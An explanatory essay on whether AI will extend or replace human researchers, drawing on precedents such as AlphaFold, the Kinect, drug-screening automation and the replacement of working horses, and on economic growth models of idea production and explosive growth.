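Electronic computers helped meteorologists so much because arithmetic had been holding them back. Drug companies also automated several research tasks, with more disappointing results.

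Chemists used to make candidate drugs one molecule at a time. In combinatorial chemistry, which drug companies adopted widely in the 1990s, chemists join chemical building blocks in every possible combination. With 100 blocks to choose from at each of three positions in a molecule, 300 blocks give a million molecules. In high-throughput screening, robots test such collections against a protein involved in a disease. Gene sequencing machines took over the slow work of reading the genes that code for proteins.

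In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues described how the tools of drug research had improved. A chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many molecules in a year as before. Testing a collection of molecules against a protein cost a tenth of what it had in the mid-1990s, and gene sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet companies were spending far more to get roughly as many drugs. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950.

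Chemists responded by making smaller collections of molecules that shared features with successful drugs. David Newman and Gordon Cragg, who tracked where new drugs came from, could find only one wholly new drug from combinatorial chemistry, the cancer treatment sorafenib, among those approved between 1981 and 2010.

The decline was already under way in the 1950s, so automation did not start it. Scannell and colleagues thought that regulators had become more cautious, that companies had spent carelessly, and that each new drug had to improve on a growing stock of good, cheap ones. They also suspected that companies had relied too heavily on testing huge numbers of molecules against single proteins, since a molecule that works on a protein in a dish often fails in a patient. Scannell and Jim Bosley modelled this problem in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) and found that a slightly better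 way of predicting which molecules will work in people can be worth more than testing ten or even a hundred times as many.

The number of new drugs approved per dollar of research spending stopped falling around 2010. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Ringel, Scannell and colleagues partly credited better information about the causes of disease, including from human genetics. Cheap sequencing may therefore have eventually helped drug development, but only after researchers had spent years learning what the genes did.

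### The Kinect

In November 2010 Microsoft began selling the Kinect, a $150 video game accessory that tracked a player's body in three dimensions. Until then, researchers who studied motion had needed expensive equipment and had often written their own software to reconstruct a moving body from camera images. Within a week of the launch, a programmer published code that connected the Kinect to an ordinary computer, so anybody could cheaply track body movements that had taken specialists a great deal of work to capture.

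Researchers had not expected the Kinect, so economists could compare their work before and after its release with little worry that they had prepared for it. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, found that researchers produced more afterward, on topics that were more varied and further from their earlier work. These effects appeared among people who already studied motion sensing and were stronger among those who had not. In *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (2018), Teodoridis found that newcomers to the field tended to team up with generalists rather than motion-sensing specialists. The Kinect had made part of the specialists' knowledge available to anyone who bought one.

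Research output rose quickly in this case, if publications are a fair measure of it. Capturing motion had been an obstacle, and many researchers had ideas for what to do once it was gone.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold resembles today's AI more closely than the Kinect does, and it took over a task that many scientists had built their careers on. Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and the shape a chain folds into helps determine what the protein does. Sequencing is so cheap that biologists know the amino acids of hundreds of millions of proteins. But finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). Structural biologists, who specialise in this work, have solved about 130,000 unique structures since the 1970s.

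In 2020 Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes from amino-acid sequences almost as accurately as experiments could measure them. In July 2021 it released 365,000 predictions for free, and a year later the total was more than 200 million.

Structural biologists nevertheless kept determining protein structures by experiment. Hill and Stein counted the experimental structures that researchers deposited in the field's public database from 2017 to early 2024 and found no drop after AlphaFold's release in July 2021. More than 60 per cent of the structures near the end of the period came from data collected after the release, so the biologists were not just finishing old projects. Leading journals kept publishing the results at about the same rate. On the whole, researchers did not switch to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, although Hill and Stein cite a study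 by Qian (2026) that finds such a switch within narrow groups of proteins.

AlphaFold changed how researchers did the experiments. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the protein's shape. The last step is much easier if they can start from the known structure of a similar protein. For proteins with no known relative, researchers had managed to use this shortcut just under half the time. After AlphaFold, the figure rose by 21 percentage points, because they could start from a predicted structure instead. In *AlphaFold two years on*, Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool (2024) found that by January 2023 there were already about 850 experimental structures whose accompanying papers used AlphaFold.

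Structural biologists have good scientific reasons to keep doing experiments. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that about 10 per cent of the amino acids AlphaFold places with very high confidence are meaningfully misplaced. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a biologist may need to know its shape with a drug attached. Hill and Stein also raise the possibility that structural biologists keep doing experiments that are no longer worth the cost, because many have permanent jobs and prefer the work they trained for. The fact that researchers are still working therefore does not prove that they are still necessary for research.

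Google DeepMind (2025) cites a more impressive finding that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40 per cent more novel experimental structures. The figure comes from Innovation Growth Lab's (2025) analysis of 5 million publications, patents and protein structures. The lab describes its assessment as independent and acknowledges support from Google DeepMind. The finding is an association, and it can be true even though the total number of structures submitted has hardly changed. Hill and Stein cite evidence that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to take up AlphaFold, and they would have submitted more structures than their colleagues anyway.

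AlphaFold also affected whom structural biologists worked with. According to *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025), its effect on their collaboration with computer scientists shrank between 2022 and 2024. This is probably because easier software and better tutorials let biologists manage without computer scientists.

The effects were larger among biologists who use structures but do not solve them. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one. Papers about the unsolved proteins increased by 16 to 25 per cent relative to papers about the others, and by 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. These figures are relative, so they could partly reflect biologists switching to the unsolved proteins without publishing more overall. The biochemist Andrea Pauli, for instance, wanted to know how an egg recognises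 sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for Tmem81, a protein that nobody had linked to reproduction, helped her team guess that it was one of three sperm proteins that work together in this recognition, which they then tested by experiment.

Hill and Stein have so far found no significant increase in published tests of potential drugs against the newly predicted proteins, but the estimate is imprecise, and drug companies never publish many of their tests. They tentatively suggest that before looking for a drug, researchers need to know not only a protein's shape but also what it does and what part it plays in a disease. Sequencing had left biologists with many proteins whose shapes they didn't know, and they now have shapes for far more proteins than they can explain.

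### Machines that helped to make better machines

Some technologies, unlike AlphaFold, have helped to improve themselves. This matters for AI because people who expect it to replace researchers often expect AI systems to design their own successors.

A lathe can cut accurate parts only if its own parts are accurate. Around 1800 the London engineer Henry Maudslay built a lathe in which a long screw moved the cutting tool at a steady rate. Any error in that screw reappeared in every screw the lathe cut, so Maudslay took great care to make it accurate. Better screws then made better lathes possible. Joseph Whitworth and other engineers who had worked for Maudslay later built more accurate machine tools, which their customers used to make engines, looms and more machine tools.

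People were essential at every turn of this loop. A lathe that nobody corrected would have passed its errors on to the next one. Skilled workers measured and removed these errors, often by scraping the metal by hand, and engineers thought of new kinds of machines, such as planing machines for flat surfaces.

Computers have played a larger part in their own design. In the early 1970s, Intel's engineers drew the roughly 2,300 transistors of the company's first microprocessor by hand. Other engineers soon had programs to simulate a circuit before building it, and by the late 1980s they could describe in writing what a chip should do and have software work out the arrangement of its logic gates. In 2024, a $299 graphics card that Baily and colleagues use as an example had 18.9 billion transistors, too many for anybody to draw. They calculate that computing power on such cards became 24 per cent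 cheaper each year from 2007 to 2024.

The software did not reduce the industry's need for researchers. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip as it had in the early 1970s. Engineers still decided what each chip was for and checked that the design worked, while physicists and chemists worked out how to make transistors smaller. In 2021 Google researchers reported that an AI system had laid out parts of the company's AI chips in under six hours. Other researchers disputed how much better this was than existing software, and layout is only one of the tasks involved in making better chips.

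### Tasks to move to

These cases support extension, because machines took over tasks, and sometimes whole occupations, but researchers moved to the tasks that were left. Whether they then produced more depended on whether the machines removed what had been holding them back. Arithmetic had held back meteorologists, and the difficulty of capturing motion had held back the people who bought a Kinect, but a shortage of molecules had not been the main obstacle for drug companies.

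Researchers could move on to other work because each machine did only one kind of task. ENIAC could not choose equations, and a screening robot could not tell which proteins mattered in a disease. Deep learning was still limited in this way when Cockburn and colleagues called it a method of invention. They noted that its recent advances needed a good deal of human planning and applied to fairly narrow problems.

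None of the cases involved a machine that could also learn the tasks people moved to, so they cannot show what would happen if one did. A human computer in 1945 could learn to program because no machine was learning to program at the same time. Biologists with 200 million predicted protein shapes can now study what the proteins do, but developers are already building AI research agents meant to ask such questions and design experiments to answer them.

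## Why does it matter whether people or machines do the research?

In economists' models of growth, if research needs people, the long-run pace of discovery depends on how fast the number of researchers can grow. If machines can do the research, new ideas can raise output, some of the extra output can pay for more machines, and those machines can find more ideas. This loop might raise growth slightly or make it accelerate without limit, depending on a few numbers that economists can estimate only roughly.

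### Ideas and skills

Every farmer in the world can use the same method of rotating crops at once, whereas only one farmer at a time can use a given tractor. Economists call the method nonrival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Romer built a theory of growth on this property in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) and later shared a Nobel prize for the work.

His example is a hard disk. Suppose engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk, and a factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 disks a year. To make twice as many, the company needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design. If it also doubles the design hours and gets a 30-megabyte disk, it produces three times as much storage from twice the inputs.

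An engineer's skill is tied to one body, so it is rival, meaning that it can't be used in two places at once. Training a second engineer takes as much work as training the first, and each engineer's skill is lost when they die. Research has therefore always combined existing ideas, which every researcher can use, with skilled people, who can each do only one job at a time.

AI could change this. Romer counts software among nonrival goods, and a trained AI system is software. A company that had trained one to do research could copy it for almost nothing, though running the copies would take computing power, which is rival. Inference Magazine argues that AI companies would have no reason to run even one copy unless it had better ideas than their best researchers, because it would use computing power they need for experiments. But companies can buy chips much faster than a country can raise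 and educate scientists.

### The research production function

Romer assumed that the flow of new ideas is proportional to the number of researchers multiplied by the stock of existing ideas. Each researcher then becomes more productive as ideas accumulate, so a fixed number of researchers can keep the stock growing at a constant rate for ever, and more researchers make it grow faster. He conceded that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model".

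The second prediction fits history badly. American growth has averaged about 2 per cent a year for two centuries despite large increases in research spending, as Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) note in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a more general research production function, an equation that relates the flow of new ideas to research effort and to the stock of existing ideas:

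flow of new ideas = δ × R^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually infer from total factor productivity. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets how productive research is in general.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add to the number of ideas found. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas in a year. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers find only 41 per cent more, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work.

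The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old ideas help on balance, as Brahe's observations helped Kepler, and negative if researchers find the easy ideas first and leave the hard ones. Romer's equation is the case where λ and φ are both 1.

To get the growth rate of ideas, divide both sides by A:

growth rate of ideas = δ × R^λ × A^(φ − 1)

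When φ is below 1, the growing stock of ideas pulls this rate down, while growing research effort pushes it up. The rate stays constant when the two effects cancel, which happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals (1 − φ) times the growth rate of ideas. Rearranging gives the steady growth rate:

steady growth rate of ideas = λ × growth rate of research effort ÷ (1 − φ)

If ideas grow faster than the steady rate, the stock of ideas builds up too quickly for the growth in research effort to compensate, and growth slows towards that rate.

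If λ = 1 and φ = −2, then 1 − φ is 3. Research effort growing by 3 per cent a year then gives 1 per cent growth in ideas, and effort growing by 30 per cent a year gives 10 per cent. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much effort to keep ideas growing at the same rate.

Neither the amount of research effort nor δ appears in the formula for steady growth. Only the growth of effort matters in the long run, and a tool can affect that growth differently from a machine researcher. Suppose ideas have been growing by 1 per cent a year. In one case, a new tool makes every researcher ten times as productive, and the number of researchers keeps growing by 3 per cent a year. In the other, machines take over research and at first do only as much as people did, but investment in more machines makes research effort grow by 30 per cent a year. The table uses the same values of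 λ and φ and continuous compounding.

| | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of ideas with the tool (per cent a year) | 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Stock of ideas with the tool | 1 | 1.65 | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| Growth of ideas with the machines (per cent a year) | 1 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Stock of ideas with the machines | 1 | 1.43 | 3.45 | 9.33 |

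The tool looks like the greater breakthrough for about 13 years. In the long run, the stock of ideas is about 2.15 times as large as it would have been without the tool, and growth returns to 1 per cent.

A tool that kept improving could increase research effort about as fast as replacing researchers with machines would, if it made each researcher 27 per cent more productive every year on top of the 3 per cent growth in their numbers. So extension leads to slower growth than replacement only if there is a limit to how much AI can multiply one person's output, which depends on the tasks AI cannot do.

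### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The values in the example are based on empirical research. The formula implies that the growth rate of productivity divided by the growth rate of research effort equals λ ÷ (1 − φ). In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared productivity growth with research effort across industries, products and firms. They found that research effort was rising substantially while each researcher's contribution to growth was falling sharply. Trammell and Korinek (2023) take a ratio of about one third from that work in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the models in this field. With that ratio, φ is −2 if λ is 1.

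Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of researchers needed to keep doubling the transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold in about four decades, or roughly 7 per cent a year. The number of transistors doubled every two years, which is growth of about 35 per cent a year. The ratio of transistor growth to researcher growth is about 5, which makes φ about 0.8 if λ is 1. Each doubling required only about 15 per cent more researchers, compared with eight times as many for each doubling of productivity in the economy as a whole. Ideas were getting harder to find in both cases, but much more slowly for chips. Trammell and Korinek warn that the figure for chips assumes the industry gained nothing from research elsewhere, when it drew heavily on physics and chemistry.

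Part of the apparent decline may come from a drop in researchers' average ability. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), whose work Trammell and Korinek review, argue that it fell as a larger share of the population went into research. Without this effect, they estimate the ratio at about three fifths. Machine researchers could avoid the problem, since a company could make every copy from its best system.

Fort and colleagues doubt that ideas have become harder to find. They object that Bloom and colleagues treat growth in output as growth in ideas, and they use patents to measure ideas separately. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017 for American firms as a whole, but fell among those listed on the stock market, which many earlier studies relied on. A firm that raised its research spending by 10 per cent obtained about 2.6 per cent more patents at the start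 of the period and 4.8 per cent more at the end. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity also stayed fairly steady, so Fort and colleagues conclude that something other than a shortage of ideas has been holding growth back.

Patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and the most valuable kinds may be the ones nobody patents. But if their findings are right, φ is probably higher than −2, and it would be easier for machine researchers to keep ideas growing. Those ideas might then add less to the economy than the formula implies, because whatever has been slowing growth would remain.

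### Plenty of combinations

If researchers make new ideas by combining old ones, there is no obvious reason for new ideas ever to run short. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and two hundred make 19,900. The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory on this in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). One of his examples is Thomas Edison, who got the idea of lighting homes from an electrical network by combining his light bulb with the existing system for distributing gas.

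Most pairs of ideas are useless, and somebody has to find the good ones and turn them into something that works. The number of possible combinations soon outgrows anybody's ability to examine them, so Weitzman thought that the scarce resource was the capacity to develop ideas rather than the supply of them. This makes it especially important whether AI extends human research or replaces the researchers. If the capacity consists of people's time, AI can make that time go further by ranking combinations or running tests. If machines can also develop the ideas, investment can increase the capacity directly.

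Machines might also consider combinations of ideas that people cannot. Agrawal and colleagues (2019), in work that Trammell and Korinek cite, suggest that ideas get harder to find partly because a human brain can hold only a few at once. Large AI systems might not have this limit, in which case φ would be higher for them than it has been for people.

More research capacity doesn't guarantee that companies will use it on the most valuable combinations of ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that choose how distant the ideas they combine are. Combining distant ideas fails more often, but leads to bigger advances and larger profits when it succeeds. In the model, AI extends human research, doing a fraction of the tasks while people do the rest. It makes every combination easier, especially distant ones.

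But rivals also have AI, so a company that makes an advance has less time to profit from it before one of them overtakes it. Under certain conditions, companies therefore try more distant combinations as AI begins to take over research tasks, but return to safer ones once AI does more than a certain share of those tasks. Growth may still rise because advances come more often, or it may rise and then fall. These results come from theory and a numerical simulation, so they show only that AI could make research less adventurous, even while making adventurous research easier.

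### When machines become the researchers

If AI extends human research, total research effort is the number of researchers multiplied by how productive AI makes each of them. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a while, as it has for decades, but not forever.

If machines replace researchers, the amount of research depends on the number of machines, which depends on investment. New ideas raise output, and some of that output can be invested in more machines, which produce more ideas. A similar loop may have driven early growth, when more food allowed more people to live and have ideas.

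Trammell and Korinek work through a case in which machines do all the research but people are still necessary for producing goods and services. Output is then roughly proportional to A × L, where L is the number of workers. If the number of machine researchers grows in line with output, A × L can take the place of R in Jones's equation:

growth rate of ideas = δ × L^λ × A^(λ + φ − 1)

When λ + φ is less than 1, the growing stock of ideas still slows growth, though less than before. Steady growth still needs a growing population, but the growth rate of ideas rises from λn ÷ (1 − φ) to λn ÷ (1 − φ − λ), where n is the population's growth rate. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, it rises from a third of n to half of n. If λ + φ is 1, ideas can grow at a constant rate even with a constant population.

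When λ + φ is more than 1, every new idea makes ideas grow faster, and growth is explosive. In the simplest example, λ and φ are both 1, so the growth rate is proportional to the stock of ideas. If it starts at 1 per cent a year, the stock doubles after 50 years, again after 25 more, and again after another 12.5. Infinitely many doublings fit into the first hundred years. Nothing real can become infinite, so this result means that growth accelerates until something the model leaves out stops it.

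Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that machines need not take over completely for this to happen. In the version that Trammell and Korinek give, machines and people both contribute to production and to research. The exponent α (alpha) says how strongly output responds to machines and other capital, and ξ (xi) says the same for research. With a constant population:

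output is proportional to A × K^α

flow of new ideas is proportional to K^ξ × A^φ

K is the stock of capital, which grows with output. A new idea raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again, so in the end capital grows in proportion to A^(1 ÷ (1 − α)). Putting this into the second line gives the condition for explosive growth:

ξ ÷ (1 − α) > 1 − φ

If the two sides are equal, growth is steady even though the population is not growing. If the left side is smaller, ideas keep accumulating but their growth rate falls towards zero unless the population grows.

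In this version, there would be no output and no research without people. Explosive growth can still happen without AI replacing the researchers, but companies must always be able to make up for a shortage of people by adding enough machines. They can do so here because the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is 1. If it were below 1, people would become a bottleneck.

The next table applies both conditions to the three estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find, assuming that machines do all the research. The third column covers the case where production still needs people and the population grows by 1 per cent a year. The last column shows how large α must be for growth to become explosive.

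| Estimate | λ ÷ (1 − φ) | Long-run growth of ideas, human researchers → machine researchers (per cent a year) | α needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1/3 | 0.33 → 0.5 | above 0.67 |
| Whole economy, adjusted for researchers' ability | 3/5 | 0.6 → 1.5 | above 0.4 |
| Computer chips | 5 | 5 → explosive | any value |

Capital earns about a third of income today, which suggests an α of about a third. On the economy-wide estimates, replacing the researchers would therefore not be enough to make growth explosive. Machines would also have to take over much of ordinary production. If they took over all of it, α would be 1 and growth would be explosive for any value of φ, provided machines contributed to research at all. The row for chips applies to the whole economy only if every kind of research goes as well as chip research has. That is unlikely, but the row is relevant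 to whether AI research could accelerate on its own.

Growth could also be much faster at first than in the long run. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI systems could match the human brain and used computing power as efficiently, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, so the true number could be far higher or lower. That stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months for six years. If research effort grew at that pace, the growth rate of ideas would approach roughly 30 per cent a year, even with φ at −2. The size of the economy would eventually limit spending on chips, but that spending has room to rise, since information-processing equipment takes less than 2 per cent of American GDP. Before reaching that limit, the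 machines might also work out how to automate production, in which case growth would not fall back.

### Which assumptions matter most?

All of this holds only if machines can do every essential part of research, or if extra machines can at least make up for a shortage of researchers. Otherwise the number of researchers would again limit research effort, no matter how many chips there were.

The value of λ matters almost as much, and economists know little about it. Bloom and colleagues' method gives only the ratio of λ to 1 − φ. A λ of 1 with a φ of −2 fits the record as well as a λ of 0.1 with a φ of 0.7, because the ratio is one third in both cases. But a tenfold increase in research effort would at first make ideas arrive ten times as fast in the first case and only 26 per cent faster in the second. If each experiment has to wait for the result of the one before, research may have a maximum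 speed, however many researchers there are. AI would then bring research closer to that speed without making growth explosive.

Trammell and Korinek suggest that λ could be higher for machines than for people. An extra human researcher is a separate brain that can exchange thoughts with others only slowly, whereas a company could use extra chips to build one larger system. But they also point out that much useful knowledge comes from making and using things. If research needs that kind of information as well as thought, millions of brilliant machine researchers would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to supply it.

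Someone also has to be willing to pay for the research. The companies in Bazzichi and colleagues' model lose their profits sooner when rivals innovate faster, and in other models this discourages research altogether. Aghion, Jones and Jones describe a case in which partly automating research slows growth. In their example, innovation takes two stages and AI speeds up only one, which shortens the time a company can profit from succeeding at the other. Governments could counter this by paying for research themselves, as they already do for much basic science.

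Finally, more machines need more energy, metal and land. Trammell and Korinek do not expect this to stop growth soon, because natural resources account for less than 5 per cent of income and the Earth receives more than 5,000 times as much energy from the sun as people use. The resource share of income could rise sharply if everything else became plentiful. If machines then needed resources in nearly fixed proportions, growth would depend on finding ways to use less of them. In that case, with φ at −2, growth would eventually slow even if machines did all the research and production.

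## Has an input that growth depended on ever been replaced?

For machines to take over research, capital would have to supply something that only people have supplied so far. Nobody has seen that happen, so people who expect it rely on indirect precedents. One is the long history of economic growth, which seems to have sped up as the number of possible inventors rose. The others are farmland, working horses and human chess players, which all lost roles that once looked secure.

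### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of human history from two assumptions. The first is that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on the size of the population. Since everyone can use an invention, doubling the population then doubles the rate at which technology improves. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that for most of history better technology led to a larger population but no lasting rise in income per person, because extra food kept more children alive until income fell back to its old level.

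Together these assumptions imply that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which makes growth explosive. The first three columns below come from Kremer's data. The last is the growth rate divided by the population, which would be constant if the model were exactly right.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth over the following period (per cent a year) | Growth rate per billion people |
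|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 1.1 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.3 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.6 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The last column varies by a factor of three or four while the population grows more than a thousandfold. The table leaves out some bad centuries, such as the 1300s, when the Black Death killed about a third of Europe. Across all 37 periods in Kremer's data, which begin a million years ago, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people.

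The end of the last ice age allowed a second test. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, and almost no inventions passed between them until about 1500. By then, the larger the region, the more advanced its technology was. The Aztecs and Maya had built cities but were behind the Old World, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120. That calculation ignores other differences between the regions, such as the Old World having more plants and animals suited to farming.

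Kremer also considered whether existing ideas might have led to new ones at an increasing rate, regardless of population size. To fit the population record, the exponent φ in the research production function would have to be about 4. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so it should then have improved eight times as fast, but nothing like that happened. Kremer found it more plausible that research requires human activity. His evidence therefore supports the claim that more researchers bring faster progress, but it covers only human researchers.

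### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) applied a similar idea to the value of everything the world produces. His series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and reaches nearly $74 trillion in 2019. He fitted a model in which growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger but is also subject to random shocks. When he ran the model forward from 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047, give or take 16 years.

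Roodman does not expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could spike or collapse, and he thinks AI is the most likely route to another economic explosion. He also tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and using it to predict the next figure. It predicted much less growth than occurred in the 19th century and more than has occurred since 1990.

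The first of these errors suggests that the Industrial Revolution was a break with the past rather than part of a steady acceleration. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, had already described history this way. In his preferred account, the economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and is now moving towards a doubling time of about six years under industry. If the next jump were as large as the last two, the economy would double about every two weeks. The abstract of a later version of the paper gives a doubling time of days.

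This forecast rests on two jumps, and the same method predicts timing badly. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, a new mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson suggests that a new mode might be spotted early, as a small activity that grows much faster than everything around it. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. But he adds that most fast-growing activities slow down once they reach the limits of the wider economy.

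The figures for early history may be too poor to show whether growth accelerated steadily or jumped. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He concluded that a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration. In reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably worthless for this purpose, since a 50 per cent error in the population of the Roman era could hide an acceleration or create a false one. But growth has clearly sped up since 1500, the period with the best data, and he thought a model with several separate jumps needs so many adjustable parameters that a good fit is weak evidence for it.

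Garfinkel's objection is a good reason to ignore any specific date, such as 2047. It weakens the idea that more inventors produce more ideas less, because evidence from isolated regions and from better-recorded centuries also supports that idea. A history of jumps in growth also doesn't rule out another jump.

### How the loop broke

Kremer's model also explains why the acceleration ended. Families can have only so many children, which limits how fast a population can grow, but technology kept improving at a faster and faster rate. Eventually output grew faster than the population, and incomes rose. Above a certain income, people began to have fewer children, perhaps because their time had become more valuable and they wanted more schooling for each child.

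World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman. If the old pattern of half a percentage point of growth for every billion people had continued, today's population of more than 8 billion would be growing by over 4 per cent a year instead of less than 1 per cent. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended the pattern and announced, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

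Rising incomes therefore broke the link between output and the number of inventors. Machine researchers might restore it, because a richer company can buy more chips, whereas richer families usually don't have more children. Growth could then become explosive again, as it does in the models of machine research and in those that Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* reviews. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* raises the main objection, which is that growth would settle down if returns to investment were even slightly weaker than such forecasts assume.

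Population history cannot show which side of that edge a world of machine researchers would be on. It also leaves out the hardest part of the argument, which is whether software can supply everything research needs. Additional people brought all of it, including hands, curiosity and the ability to learn whatever job came next, and additional chips would continue the pattern only if the software running on them could do the same.

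### Land

For most of history, land limited growth much as a shortage of researchers might now. Food, firewood and fodder for horses all came from land, and nobody could make more of it. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) shows how tight this limit was in England. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose because each worker had more land. Wages then fell as the population recovered, and in 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels.

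Land later became less of a limit on output. After 1760, England's population and its stock of buildings and machines grew very quickly. If land had been as important as before, rents should have soared, but they rose only modestly. From this, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of output with respect to land, which measures how strongly output responds to the amount of land, fell from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 by 1860. Doubling the number of workers and machines on the same land raises output by 38 per cent at the first value and by 64 per cent at the second.

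They attribute land's declining importance to steam engines, which let England get its energy from coal instead of from fields and forests. This decline accounts for much of what had looked like better technology. English productivity growth in the early 19th century is estimated at 16 per cent a decade if land's importance is held constant, but only 5 per cent if it is allowed to fall.

*Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay based on these results, argues that the move away from land would have been enough to cause the take-off even with no other gain in productivity. By the same reasoning, AI could cause a similar take-off by making labour, the input that limits growth today, less important. Bouscasse and colleagues do not claim that substitution was sufficient. In their estimates, productivity had been growing since 1600, and it grew faster after 1810 even after accounting for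 land. Britain also came to depend on land abroad, relying on American fields for its cotton and on imported grain for some of its food. This would have held down English rents without making the economy as a whole less dependent on land.

The take-off was also slow compared with what some people expect of AI. Britain's total output grew by about 2 per cent a year in the first half of the 19th century.

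The essay suggests it would be useful to measure wages as a share of the cost of AI services, counting everyone from chip designers to the builders of data centres and power stations. If AI is replacing labour as coal replaced land, that share should be shrinking. The author knows of no serious attempt to estimate it, and notes that labour's share of income in the whole economy has not fallen much in the 2020s.

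Unlike researchers, land was never a source of ideas. Freeing the economy from land removed a limit on what people could do with their ideas, but the ideas still came from people. Land was not fully replaced either, since it still mattered a good deal in 1860 and people still eat food grown on it.

### Horses

Working horses came much closer to full replacement. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief warned that computers might replace human labour as tractors had replaced horses. The table gives rounded American figures from official counts.

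| Year | Horses and mules on farms (millions) | Tractors on farms | Registered cars (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 1920 | 26 | 246,000 | 8 |
| 1930 | 19 | 920,000 | 23 |
| 1940 | 14 | 1.6 million | 27 |
| 1950 | 8 | 3.4 million | 40 |
| 1960 | 3 | 4.7 million | 62 |

In the years before those shown in the table, the number of horses and mules in the United States rose roughly sixfold, from about 4 million in 1840, when the country's railways were new, to its 1910 level. Trains replaced horses on long journeys, but they also carried far more goods, which horses had to haul to and from stations. New machines such as the mechanical reaper also needed horses to pull them. An observer in 1900 could have pointed to 60 years of sound evidence that machines made horses more useful, but that evidence did not apply to a machine that could do the pulling itself.

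Even then the change took about 40 years. Early tractors were good at ploughing but too clumsy to weed between rows of growing corn or cotton, so a farmer who bought one often kept a team of horses. In 1924 International Harvester began selling the Farmall, which was narrow and high enough to drive between the rows. Once a tractor could do nearly all of a team's work, keeping the team made little sense, because horses eat whether or not they are working. Around 1915, roughly a quarter of American cropland went to feeding them. The economic historian Gregory Clark points out that there was always some wage at which horses could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

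Horses are the strongest precedent for replacement. People had relied on them for thousands of years, and earlier machines had increased the demand for them, but they were still replaced once one machine could do all the tasks that remained.

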